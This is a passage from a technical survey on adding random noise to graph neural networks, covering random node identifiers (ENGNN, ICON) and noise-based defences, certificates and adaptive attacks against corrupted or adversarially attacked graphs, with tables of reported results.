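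A second dataset, CEXP, shows why the original features should stay. In half of its pairs, a few added edges make the graphs distinguishable by 1-WL. A GCN whose 64 input dimensions were all random had no information about node types, and its accuracy stayed below 60% on these easier pairs but reached 91% on the harder ones. With half of the dimensions random and the other half encoding the node type, the GCN had perfect accuracy on both. Making only an eighth of the dimensions random also worked well.

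### Results from 2026

Abboud and colleagues' theorem does not specify an architecture and covers undirected graphs without features. Gonon and colleagues extended universality to a specific architecture built from ordinary feedforward networks, and to directed graphs with features on nodes and edges. Their result applies to graphs up to a fixed maximum size, with features that can take any values. Averaging the network's output over several draws of the random features preserves universality.

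Part of their proof concerns how finely the network must distinguish the random numbers. If $N$ nodes each draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network divides this range into $M$ equal cells, the chance that no two nodes share a cell is at least $1 - N^2/M$. With 20 nodes, 40,000 cells are enough to make this chance at least 99%. The number of cells this bound requires grows with the square of the number of nodes.

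Gonon and colleagues also derived approximation rates, which limit how large a network has to be for a given accuracy. For functions with at least two bounded derivatives and features between 0 and 1, the rates bound the number of layers and nonzero weights that are sufficient. They do not bound the number of training examples, which matters more in practice.

In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) study what a GNN can compute if its answer must be the same for every choice of distinct identifiers, not just for most choices. Under this condition, a GNN that sums over neighbours and uses only continuous functions cannot even determine whether a node lies on a triangle.

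The reason is that the hexagon can be wrapped twice around a triangle, so that opposite nodes of the hexagon land on the same corner. If opposite nodes had equal identifiers, each node would receive the same messages as its corner of the triangle. The identifiers have to differ, but the difference can be arbitrarily small, and a continuous network then gives almost the same output for both graphs. If the network outputs a number above zero, meaning "yes", for the triangle, it also does so for a hexagon whose opposite nodes have close enough identifiers. Because the output must not depend on the identifiers, the network has to output "yes" for the hexagon, whatever its identifiers.

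This does not contradict the universality theorems, which allow errors on a small share of draws. The obstacle also disappears if any two identifiers differ by at least a fixed amount, because a continuous network can then compute any property of a node's surroundings within a fixed radius. This supports drawing identifiers from evenly spaced values, as Sato and colleagues did, although two nodes can still draw the same value.

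### Why random values require more examples

To a network without special precautions, one graph with two sets of random numbers is two different inputs. Wang and Zhang (2025) turn this into a bound in *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally*. The number of training examples sufficient for an error of $\epsilon$, with failure probability $\delta$, is of order

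$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,N_G\,N_Z\ln N_Y + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

where $N_G$, $N_Z$ and $N_Y$ measure the size of the sets of possible graphs, noise values and labels. Each is a covering number, the smallest number of points needed so that everything in the set lies within a certain distance of one of them. For numbers between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.05, ten points are enough. For three nodes with one random number each, it takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 points, if the distance is the largest difference in any of the three numbers.

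$N_Z$ is 1 without noise and 1,000 in the example, so the noise makes the first term of the bound a thousand times as large. When the output depends less on the noise, the covering number allows a greater distance, and $N_Z$ falls to 1 if the network ignores the noise.

The bound gives a plausible reason why random features harm generalisation, but it greatly overstates the harm. For 20 nodes with eight random numbers each, $N_Z$ would be $10^{160}$. The bound also counts every combination of graph and noise as a separate example, even though redrawing the noise produces new combinations from the same labelled graph.

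### ENGNN: ignoring the order of the noise channels

Eight random numbers per node give eight noise channels, whose order is arbitrary. Wang and Zhang designed the Equivariant Noise GNN (ENGNN) so that reordering the channels leaves the prediction unchanged. According to their analysis, this divides $N_Z$ by about $C!$ for $C$ channels, or 40,320 for eight. The factor is approximate because swapping two equal channels changes nothing. This reduction is tiny compared with $10^{160}$, so the bound alone cannot explain ENGNN's results.

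Each node in ENGNN has an ordinary vector and a table with one column for each noise channel. A layer first summarises each channel over the whole graph and attaches the summary to that channel's column. It then applies the same transformation to each of a node's columns, adds up the results so that column order has no effect, and appends the total to the node's ordinary vector. Next, for each node, it sums transformed versions of the neighbours' vectors. Finally, small neural networks use these neighbour sums to update the ordinary vectors and the tables.

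Wang and Zhang compared ENGNN with the same network without noise, and with an ordinary message-passing network that receives the noise directly:

| Dataset and metric | No noise | Noise, ordinary network | ENGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, accuracy (%) | 87.36 | 20.11 | 88.85 |
| Pubmed, accuracy (%) | 89.53 | 69.28 | 89.79 |
| Chameleon, accuracy (%) | 67.18 | 41.25 | 71.40 |
| ogbl-collab, Hits@50 (%) | 62.84 | 7.35 | 63.69 |
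| ogbl-ppa, Hits@100 (%) | 5.62 | 39.90 | 44.97 |
| ogbl-ddi, Hits@20 (%) | 24.76 | 23.08 | 77.61 |
| Counting six-node rings, error | 0.1313 | 0.0228 | 0.0078 |
| ZINC, mean absolute error | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| ogbg-molhiv, ROC-AUC (%) | 78.27 | 77.74 | 78.51 |

The harm from plain random features varies widely. On Cora, accuracy fell to about 20%, little better than guessing among seven subject areas. On ogbg-molhiv, performance fell by only half a point. Across eight node classification datasets, random features lowered accuracy by an average of 32 points in an ordinary network. ENGNN raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, and nearly half of that gain came from one dataset, Chameleon.

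The largest gains were in link prediction, on ogbl-ppa, a graph of associations between proteins, and on ogbl-ddi. Random features can help with this task because they make it possible to estimate how many neighbours two nodes have in common, which ordinary message passing cannot count in general. If each node adds up its neighbours' random values of +1 or −1, the product of two nodes' sums equals this number on average. Common neighbours are a strong clue to missing links. In the same set of results, ranking pairs by their number of common neighbours alone scored 27.65% on ogbl-ppa, while a GCN scored 18.67%.

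The gains are large partly because the baseline is weak. The noise-free network scored 13 points below the GCN on ogbl-ppa and 12 points below on ogbl-ddi. BUDDY, a method designed for link prediction, did slightly better than ENGNN on both.

ENGNN also counted small structures accurately, including rings of up to six nodes, which the noise-free network could not do. The benefit was smaller on ZINC, a molecular regression dataset. ENGNN lowered the error there by 13%, but several networks designed to detect such structures had lower errors, below 0.085. ENGNN took 4.8 seconds per epoch on ZINC, about twice as long as the noise-free network, while one of the more powerful designs took 45 seconds.

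### Redrawing does not produce invariance

Drawing new identifiers in each pass should make a network's output depend less on their values, since no particular value stays linked to a label. Soeteman and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide, for every GNN with sum aggregation and ReLU, whether its output depends on the identifiers. But researchers can estimate the dependence by redrawing the identifiers many times.

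Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*. Their invariance ratio for an input $x$ is the share of draws that lead to the most common prediction:

$$\max_i \Pr\big[f(x) = i\big]$$

If 70% of draws give "active" and 30% give "inactive", the ratio is 0.7. It is 1 if all draws agree and at least 0.5 when there are two classes. After each epoch, the identifiers were redrawn 10,000 times for each of up to 1,000 training examples per dataset, and the ratios were averaged.

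The ratio started fairly high and in most cases fell during training. An untrained network makes little use of the identifiers, and training apparently makes it depend more on their values. After training, TransformerConv, a network with attention, had an average ratio of 0.79 on the training molecules of ogbg-molhiv. On a smaller dataset about whether molecules can enter the brain, its ratio was 0.50, so the predicted class for a typical molecule was no more stable than a coin toss.

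A network that ignores the identifiers, or always predicts the same class, has a ratio of 1, so a high ratio alone does not mean that a network is good. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also prove that invariance on the training graphs does not guarantee invariance on new ones.

Adding eight random features per node lowered the average score in all 30 combinations of five networks and six real-world datasets. The effect was severe for GraphConv, a simple GNN that treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours'. With 64 random features, its ROC-AUC on ogbg-molhiv fell from 70.27% to 56.44%. GIN lost only about one point on the same dataset. Together with the half-point loss in Wang and Zhang's network, these results suggest that the damage depends heavily on the architecture and settings.

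### ICON: penalising dependence on the identifiers

ICON (ID-Invariance through Contrast), the remedy that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose, runs the network on each graph twice, with two independent sets of identifiers. It then penalises the difference between the two sets of final node vectors:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{n\,d}\,\lVert H_1 - H_2\rVert^2$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ hold the final vectors from the two runs, $n$ is the number of nodes and $d$ is the length of each vector. Only the first run contributes to the task loss. The squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance, so this term directly penalises the variance that the identifiers cause. GRAND's consistency loss works in a similar way.

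The penalty acts only on the last layer because the earlier layers have to pass the identifiers on. To detect a triangle, a node has to receive identifiers from other nodes and compare them with its own. It could not do this if the first layer's output did not depend on the identifiers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a GNN in which every layer is invariant to the identifiers can compute only what a GNN without identifiers can.

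They also describe a three-layer network that detects triangles, in which only the last layer is invariant to the identifiers. The first layer collects the neighbours' identifiers, the second compares the collections of adjacent nodes to find common neighbours, and the third outputs yes or no. They state that this works for any distinct identifiers. By Soeteman and colleagues' theorem, a network built from continuous functions can do this only if the identifiers stay a minimum distance apart. The argument for penalising only the last layer still holds, but such a network cannot be perfectly invariant when identifiers can be arbitrarily close.

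The model may be able to lower the penalty just by rescaling. If the final vectors become half as large and the classifier's weights twice as large, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter. ICON has no separate weight for the penalty, on the grounds that dividing by $n$ and $d$ makes the two losses comparable. That division removes the effect of the graph's size but not the effect of the vectors' scale.

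In practice, ICON raised the invariance ratio on every dataset, sometimes to 1. For GraphConv on ogbg-molhiv with 64 random features, it restored the ROC-AUC from 56.44% to 68.59%, which is not clearly different from the 70.27% without identifiers. The results for eight random features are similar (ROC-AUC on ogbg-molhiv in percent, three runs):

| Network | No identifiers | Random features | ICON |
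|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | 70.27 ± 2.51 | 55.87 ± 2.33 | 70.19 ± 2.01 |
| GIN | 72.09 ± 1.01 | 70.83 ± 1.92 | 71.79 ± 1.33 |
| GAT | 72.60 ± 2.49 | 54.11 ± 2.04 | 76.33 ± 1.20 |
| TransformerConv | 70.11 ± 1.49 | 67.21 ± 1.44 | 72.98 ± 1.18 |
| GraphGPS | 72.75 ± 2.11 | 61.02 ± 3.74 | 73.92 ± 1.68 |

Using fewer random features does not solve the problem by itself. ICON did better than plain random features in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, with both 8 and 64 features.

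The comparison between ICON and no identifiers is less clear. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report that ICON with 64 features did better in 23 of 30 cases, but they count any higher average as better, including 75.01 against 74.91. With eight features, ICON has the higher average in 22 cases, by more than two standard errors in eight of them, and none of its losses is that large. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, though three runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

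It is also unclear how far the gains on real data come from the identifiers. An invariance ratio of 1 could mean that a network uses them correctly or that it ignores them. A synthetic task gives a better answer, since a network without identifiers cannot solve it fully. In this task, the network has to determine which nodes in a 100-node graph belong to a triangle (accuracy in percent):

| Network | Test graphs | No identifiers | Random features | ICON |
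|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | Same type as in training | 75.35 | 74.87 | 88.45 |
| GraphConv | More edges | 53.70 | 57.02 | 78.20 |
| GIN | Same type as in training | 76.10 | 72.15 | 90.95 |
| GIN | More edges | 56.29 | 55.01 | 71.20 |

Here ICON clearly helps the networks use the identifiers. Plain random features gave almost no benefit, although Sato and colleagues had obtained good results with them on triangles. The difference may be because every node in their graphs had three neighbours, so only the random numbers could help lower the loss. In the newer task, a network can reach about 75% accuracy from the number of neighbours alone.

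On EXP and CEXP, ICON and plain random features both reached almost 100% accuracy, but ICON needed fewer epochs. ICON runs the network twice, so its training still takes two to three times as long overall.

### Do random features regularise?

The linear GNN gives a simple answer. Append a vector of random numbers $r_u$, each with mean zero and variance $s^2$, to the features of every node, so that the prediction becomes

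$$f_v = \sum_u S_{vu}\big(x_u^\top w + r_u^\top q\big)$$

where $q$ holds the weights for the random numbers. With the squared loss, the random part adds $s^2\lVert q\rVert^2\sum_{v,u}S_{vu}^2$ to the expected loss. Noise added to the real features penalises $w$, but this penalty applies only to $q$. The best choice is $q = 0$, which leaves exactly the network without random features.

In this model, random features do not regularise. In a non-linear network they enlarge the set of functions that training can reach, whereas a regulariser normally restricts it. ICON's penalty does regularise, because it pushes the network to ignore the identifiers' values as noise.

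The main evidence that plain random features can help on real data comes from Sato and colleagues, who tested them on three small sets of molecules and proteins (ROC-AUC):

| Dataset | GIN | GIN with random features | GCN | GCN with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| NCI1 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| PROTEINS | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.812 |

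Five of the six scores rose, but only two of the gains, GIN on NCI1 and GCN on PROTEINS, were statistically significant. The scores come from the same cross-validation used to choose the settings, so they are probably somewhat too high for both versions of each network. Sato and colleagues expected small gains, because nodes in real graphs differ in their numbers of neighbours and an ordinary GIN can already distinguish most of them.

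These gains of about one point or less are much smaller than the losses in the later experiments, which reach 18 points on ogbg-molhiv and 67 on Cora. Several differences between the experiments might explain the contrast. For example, Sato and colleagues used one random number per node, not 8 or 64, and the test molecules in ogbg-molhiv have different structural frameworks from the training molecules. Even so, the claim that random features do no harm on real data is too general.

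Random features are worth trying when many nodes look alike and the target probably depends on structure that the 1-WL test misses, such as rings, triangles or common neighbours. Link prediction on graphs without informative node features is a good candidate. Random features are a poor choice for classifying nodes that already have detailed features, as in Cora. If the relevant structure is known, it is simpler to compute it directly and add it as an ordinary feature, such as the number of triangles at each node. This value is the same in every run, so the network has no random values to overfit.

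When the structure is not known in advance, ENGNN or ICON is a safer starting point than plain random features. ICON works with any existing GNN, while ENGNN requires a different aggregation step. Either should be compared with the same network without identifiers and, ideally, with plain random features averaged over several draws at test time, which takes no extra training.

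## Noise as protection against corrupted and attacked graphs

Researchers also use noise to protect a network from bad inputs, but the evidence that this works is weaker. Noise in training helps mainly against errors that resemble it. For example, noise on the features gives little protection against an attacker who changes the edges. Several published defences, including two that rely on noise, proved much less effective than they had first appeared when researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

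### Clean accuracy, random corruption and attack

Papers on robust GNNs often merge three aims. One is clean accuracy. Another is tolerance of random corruption, such as garbled text or missing edges. The last is resistance to an attacker, who picks the changes that do the most harm. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training; in a poisoning attack, before it. Each aim calls for different noise:

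| Aim | Matching noise in training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Whatever scores best on clean validation data |
| Tolerance of random feature errors | Random feature noise of the same kind and size |
| Tolerance of random edge errors | Edges deleted or added at random |
| Resistance to attacks on features | Adversarial feature perturbations as large as the attacker's |
| Resistance to attacks on edges | Adversarial changes to the edges |

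FLAG searches for harmful feature changes as an attacker would, but its users tune the step size for clean accuracy.

The linear GNN shows why feature noise need not protect against changed edges. Suppose node $v$ averages the scores $x_u^\top w$ of itself and three neighbours, all four scores are +1, and the sign of the average decides the class. Suppose also that two networks give these same scores, one with $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ and one with $\lVert w\rVert = 2$. Feature noise favours the first, because the noise penalty grows with $\lVert w\rVert^2$. An attacker who moves all four feature vectors by a length $r$ can lower the average by $r\lVert w\rVert$, so flipping the class takes a move of more than 1 in the first network and more than 0.5 in the second.

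If the attacker instead leaves the features unchanged and connects $v$ to $k$ nodes with a score of −1, the average becomes $(4-k)/(4+k)$, which turns negative at the fifth new edge in both networks. The smaller weights double the protection against changed features but add none against changed edges.

### NoisyGNN

*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) proposes NoisyGNN, which adds Gaussian noise to the hidden vectors of only selected layers because earlier work found that noise in every layer can ruin generalisation. PerturbEmbedding, by Yang and colleagues, also perturbs hidden vectors. The theory behind NoisyGNN assumes noise during both training and testing, although the paper's introduction mentions only training.

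The theory measures how far an attack can shift the distribution of the noisy output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two Gaussians with variance $\beta$ whose means differ by $\Delta$, this divergence is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2\beta$, so more noise hides the same shift better. For a two-layer GCN, the bounds are

$$\gamma_{\text{features}} = \frac{(\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\epsilon)^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{edges}} = \frac{2\,(\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert\,\epsilon)^2}{\beta}$$

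Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the attack, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The activation functions must never enlarge a difference between two inputs. The edge bound contains the feature matrix $X$ because a new edge carries a whole feature vector to another node.

The feature bound can be informative. With weight matrices of norm 1, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, it gives 0.125, so no class probability can change by more than 0.25. The edge bound is far weaker. Adding a single edge changes the adjacency matrix by a norm of 1, and one word that occurs in 400 papers is enough to give $X$ a norm of 20. The bound is then $800/\beta$. Limiting the change in probability to 0.5 would require $\beta = 1{,}600$, or noise with a standard deviation of 40. Without activation functions, no hidden vector in such a network could be longer than 20,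 so noise large enough for a useful guarantee would overwhelm the signal.

Ennadir and colleagues define robustness as an average over all changes within the budget, and state that a bounded average implies a bounded worst case, which is not true in general. If one change in a thousand flips the prediction, the average effect is tiny, but an attacker can still succeed by choosing that change. The formulas probably still hold, because the divergence calculation applies to each change separately.

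The experiments on edges compare NoisyGNN with four other defences. GNNGuard and GNN-Jaccard prune edges between dissimilar nodes, GNN-SVD keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix, and RGCN represents hidden vectors as Gaussian distributions. The accuracies below are percentages for the GCN versions, on clean graphs and after Mettack, a poisoning attack, with a budget of 10%. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs without node features, so GNN-Jaccard cannot run on it.

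| Defence | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked | PolBlogs, clean | PolBlogs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 77.5 | 74.7 | 84.5 | 84.1 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| GNN-Jaccard | 80.9 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.4 | – | – |
| GNN-SVD | 80.6 | 71.5 | 82.7 | 81.1 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| RGCN | 83.5 | 70.7 | 85.1 | 65.2 | 94.9 | 69.2 |
| NoisyGNN | 83.2 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 73.3 | 95.2 | 73.4 |

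NoisyGNN keeps its clean accuracy high, but under this attack it trails the best defence by 2 points on Cora and 11 on the other two graphs. It comes first on Citeseer, and on Cora under two other attacks. The comparison includes no undefended GCN, so it cannot show how much the noise contributed.

In a smaller experiment, Ennadir and colleagues added noise to GNNGuard and GNN-Jaccard under a 25% Mettack attack. Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.4 points, and every gain exceeded two standard errors. This is the best evidence that the noise helps against changed edges, at least when the attacker doesn't account for it.

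The results also conflict with the theory's ranking of networks. The bound is much looser for GIN, which sums over neighbours, than for GCN, and Ennadir and colleagues take this to mean that GCNs are more robust. But at a budget of 10%, the GIN version of NoisyGNN scored higher than the GCN version in nine of 12 comparisons.

On ogbn-arxiv, the attacks targeted the features instead. A gradient-based attack lowered NoisyGNN's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.9% and RGCN's from 65.1% to 63.6%. NoisyGNN lost more accuracy than RGCN and stayed ahead only because its initial accuracy was higher. Gaussian noise at the larger of two tested scales did more damage than the gradient attack, lowering NoisyGNN's accuracy to 64.3%. Since worst-case changes should hurt far more than random ones of the same size, the gradient attack either made smaller changes or was poor at finding harmful ones.

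### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns noise at test time into a guarantee. It runs the network many times on the same graph, with fresh Gaussian noise on the features in each run, and predicts the class that comes up most often. If that class has a probability $p$ above one half, the prediction cannot change as long as the total change to the features is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

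where $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

A change of length $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $r$. Of all the shapes that the winning class's region could have, the winning class loses the most probability when its region is one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The probability then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half while $r < R$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.128, and 0.99 gives 0.233.

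The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from the runs. Even if 1,000 runs all agree, $p$ is only known to be at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 0.246. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the network less accurate. Training with the same noise reduces this loss of accuracy because the network learns from similar inputs. The guarantee covers the majority prediction, not any single run, and the radius limits the combined change to all nodes.

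Smoothing with Gaussian noise on the features does not certify robustness to changes in edges. To do that, smoothing methods add and delete edges at random, and certify how many edges an attacker can add or delete without changing the model's prediction. Ennadir and colleagues used such a method on Cora and Citeseer and found higher certified accuracy for NoisyGNN than for a plain GCN.

Deleting edges at random can also protect against changed features. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and blanks out each node's features with probability $p_a$. An attacked node can influence the target's prediction only in runs where its message reaches the target. If this happens with probability $\Delta$, no class probability can change by more than $\Delta$, so the prediction is safe when the leading class is ahead by more than $2\Delta$. For a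 neighbour with a single path to the target, $\Delta = (1-p_d)(1-p_a)$. With $p_d = 0.7$ and $p_a = 0.5$, $\Delta$ is 0.15, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 0.30, whatever the attacker writes into that neighbour's features.

### Certificates that carry uncertainty through the network

Chernikova, Laber and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*, avoid the repeated runs. They describe the uncertain features by a mean and a covariance matrix and calculate how each layer changes both. Aggregation and multiplication by weights allow an exact calculation, while activation functions require an approximation. The result is a mean $\mu_y$ and a standard deviation $s_y$ for the margin by which the true class beats each other class $y$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the prediction survives a feature change of length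 $\epsilon$ if

$$\epsilon < \min_y \frac{\mu_y - s_y\sqrt{(1-\delta_y)/\delta_y}}{\sqrt2\,C}$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the part of the permitted failure rate $\delta$ assigned to class $y$, and $C$ limits how much the network can magnify a change.

The square root and $C$ both make the certificate cautious. Chernikova and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05 and split it equally among the classes. For Cora's seven classes, the square root is then 11.8, so the mean margin has to exceed nearly 12 standard deviations. If the margin were known to be Gaussian, about 2.5 would be enough. They obtain $C$ by multiplying together the largest possible magnification at each step, which gives 507 for a three-layer ReLU network on Cora and 46,994 for the same network with sigmoid activations. With a mean margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the certified radius would be 0.0037 for the ReLU network.

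Averaged over graphs and networks, the method certified 49% to 56% of the correctly classified nodes, depending on the approximation, whereas Gaussian randomised smoothing certified 99%. These percentages include every node with a positive radius, however small. On three small graphs, the method took 2 to 27 seconds, while smoothing took about 574. On larger graphs, only the method's fastest approximation was consistently quicker than smoothing. A more distinctive advantage is that the covariance matrix can represent errors that several nodes share, although the experiments on real graphs used independent noise.

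This certificate also covers only features. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) encloses all possible outputs when both features and edges are uncertain. Features and edges interact in a GCN because removing an edge changes the degrees of its nodes and therefore the weights of their remaining edges.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Certificates give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Most papers compute an attack on an ordinary GCN and feed the changed graph to the defended network. If the defence prunes edges between dissimilar nodes, this attack spends much of its budget on edges that the defence removes. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, would add edges that the defence keeps.

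Randomised defences need extra care in testing, because each run gives the attacker a different gradient. Suppose the average gradient for some feature is 1, and the defence's noise gives it a standard deviation of 5. The gradient from a single run has the right sign 58% of the time, so an attack based on single runs looks harmless. Averaging 100 runs raises this to 98%. A fair test therefore averages gradients over many draws to build the attack, then measures accuracy over many draws. It should also account for an attacker who can try again, since a change that works in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

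Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, reviewed 49 defences against changed edges, picked seven before running any experiments, and built an adaptive attack for each. Across a range of attack budgets, the defences were on average 40% less robust to these attacks than to non-adaptive ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with equal care. SVD-GCN (called GNN-SVD above) fell below 24% accuracy on a version of Cora when the attack changed 2% of the edges. A first successful attack on the Jaccard method took about half an hour of work.

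Two of the seven defences rely on noise. RGCN samples from its Gaussian hidden vectors, and GRAND drops nodes at random and penalises inconsistent predictions. GRAND kept an advantage in some settings, notably on Citeseer, but it was smaller than its developers had reported. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GRAND, whereas connecting nodes to high-degree nodes worked well against SVD-GCN. A single set of perturbed graphs is therefore unlikely to reveal the weaknesses of every defence.

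All four defences compared with NoisyGNN are among these seven, so outperforming some of them under standard attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Ennadir and colleagues describe no attack on edges that takes their noise into account. NoisyGNN may be robust, but it has not yet been tested against this kind of attack, which the other four defences failed to withstand.

### Unfair comparisons between attacks

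Comparisons between attacks can also mislead. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran over 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six datasets. They found that how target nodes are chosen and how the attacked network is trained can completely distort the results. The usual selection of targets includes few nodes with many neighbours, and such nodes are harder to attack. If a network takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, one false neighbour makes up a quarter of the average for a node with two real neighbours, but only a fiftieth for a node with 48. Some papers also tested a new attack under more favourable conditions than the older ones.

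Ngo and colleagues tuned every attacked network on clean validation data, used five random splits, and chose 50 targets per experiment, including ten with the highest degree and ten with the lowest. They also added a simple baseline attack that picks edges using only node degrees and features. With one changed edge per target on Cora, it made an undefended GCN misclassify 13% of the targets, while the more elaborate attacks reached 26% to 32%. Against GNNGuard, the baseline reached 6.3% and the others 6.7% to 8.4%, so their extra computation made little difference.

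GNNGuard's low error rates here do not contradict the results of Mujkanovic and colleagues, because Ngo and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the defence and did not study attacks tailored to its core mechanism.

### Training on attacked edges

The most direct way to resist changed edges is adversarial training on the edges instead of the features. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) corrected flaws in the learning set-up of earlier work and showed that this approach is among the best defences. A network that sees the clean test nodes during training can memorise them and seem robust to later changes. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore follow Gosch and colleagues in removing validation and test nodes from the training graph.

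Lee and Park measured the price of adversarial training on Cora. Their comparison networks also train on pseudo-labels, which are another classifier's guesses for the unlabelled nodes. This matters because pseudo-labels alone raised a GCN's accuracy under the strongest attack from 29.3% to 37.2%. The attack in this table knows the network and may change as many edges as a quarter of the test nodes' summed degrees (accuracy in percent):

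| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5 | 80.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 |
| GAT | 79.4 | 78.8 | 24.8 | 39.0 |
| APPNP | 82.3 | 81.2 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
| GPRGNN | 81.1 | 79.5 | 36.8 | 48.5 |

GPRGNN learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 11.7 points. The loss is uncertain, since the clean scores have standard deviations of about 2 points, but the gain is substantial. The GCN lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and gained nothing under attack. This fits the finding of Gosch and colleagues that flexible networks like GPRGNN adapt best to attacked edges, probably because a GCN cannot give less weight to a distance that the attacker has corrupted.

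Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such trade-off across different defences, as those with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust. Both findings can hold, since a better architecture may improve both accuracy and robustness even if adversarial training trades one for the other within a given network.

Lee and Park's own defence adds random noise to a graph's edges and trains a separate network to restore the original graph. The noise adds one and a half times as many random edges as the graph already has and deletes a fifth of all edges. At test time, the network cleans the graph up to five times before passing it to an ordinary classifier. With this defence, GPRGNN scored 64.2% under the same attack budget. On the unattacked graph, it scored 81.6%, compared with 81.4% without the cleaning step. The attack was given full knowledge of both networks, but Lee and Park ran it themselves,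 and five rounds of cleaning may make useful gradients hard to compute. An independent adaptive attack would help show how much of the 64.2% reflects real robustness.

### Feature errors that spread to edges and labels

Errors in real graphs often involve no attack on the GNN, but they still depend on one another. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop. Fraudsters write fake reviews, which corrupt a product's features. The reviews lead customers to buy unrelated products together, which creates false edges. An automatic system then assigns product categories from the reviews and purchases, so some labels are also wrong.

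Independent training noise is a poor model of corruption that spreads from features to edges and labels, because it leaves the edges and labels correct. A network trained with it learns to rely on neighbours to correct a corrupted node. Suppose a node should have a score of +1, but its false features give −1. If it has three neighbours at +1, the average over the node and its neighbours is still +0.5. If the false features also attract five similar neighbours at −1, the average falls to −0.33. Averaging then gives the wrong sign, and if the label has changed as well, training reinforces the error.

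Yeonjun In and colleagues simulate the process by corrupting the features of 10%, 30% or 50% of the nodes, linking these nodes to others with similar features, adding some random edges, and redrawing training and validation labels from the classes of each node's neighbours. Their method, DA-GNN, estimates which edges are genuine and classifies nodes on the reweighted graph. It discounts an edge that similar features could explain, because corrupted features may have caused both the similarity and the edge.

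They also removed the assumed dependencies one at a time (accuracy on Cora in percent):

| Assumed source of errors | Clean | 50% of nodes corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (DA-GNN) | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| Labels independent of features and edges | 86.2 | 68.7 |
| Edges also independent of features | 84.8 | 56.1 |
| Edges also free of other errors | 84.6 | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the link between features and edges. Removing it also withholds some inputs from parts of the network, but performance drops by only 1.4 points on the clean graph, compared with 12.6 on the corrupted one. AirGNN, an existing method for independent feature errors, reached 56.2% on the corrupted graph, about the same as the last two rows.

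Modelling the whole chain of errors may not be necessary. Combining AirGNN with a method for handling false edges gave 68.8%, within a percentage point of DA-GNN. Adding a method for handling false labels lowered this to 53.6%, so the benefits of protecting against separate kinds of error do not simply add together.

The advantage is less clear on two graphs built from Amazon reviews. The fraud in these graphs is simulated, with 100 invented users each posting ten fake reviews copied from other products, although In and colleagues call the data real-world. DA-GNN scored 61.4% at classifying car products, while SG-GSR, an earlier method for errors in features and edges, scored 62.0%. They tied at 80.2% on garden products. DA-GNN was best at predicting links between garden products, but not between car products.

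None of these experiments included FLAG or a network trained with plain feature noise, so the evidence against independent training noise is indirect. A direct test would be to train one network with independent feature noise and another with noise that also adds the edges that false features would lead to, then compare both on data with real fraud.

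## How to test whether the noise helped

Many reported gains from noise are smaller than the difference between two papers' scores for the same network without noise. The baseline score therefore matters as much to the test as the score with noise.

### How far baselines move between papers

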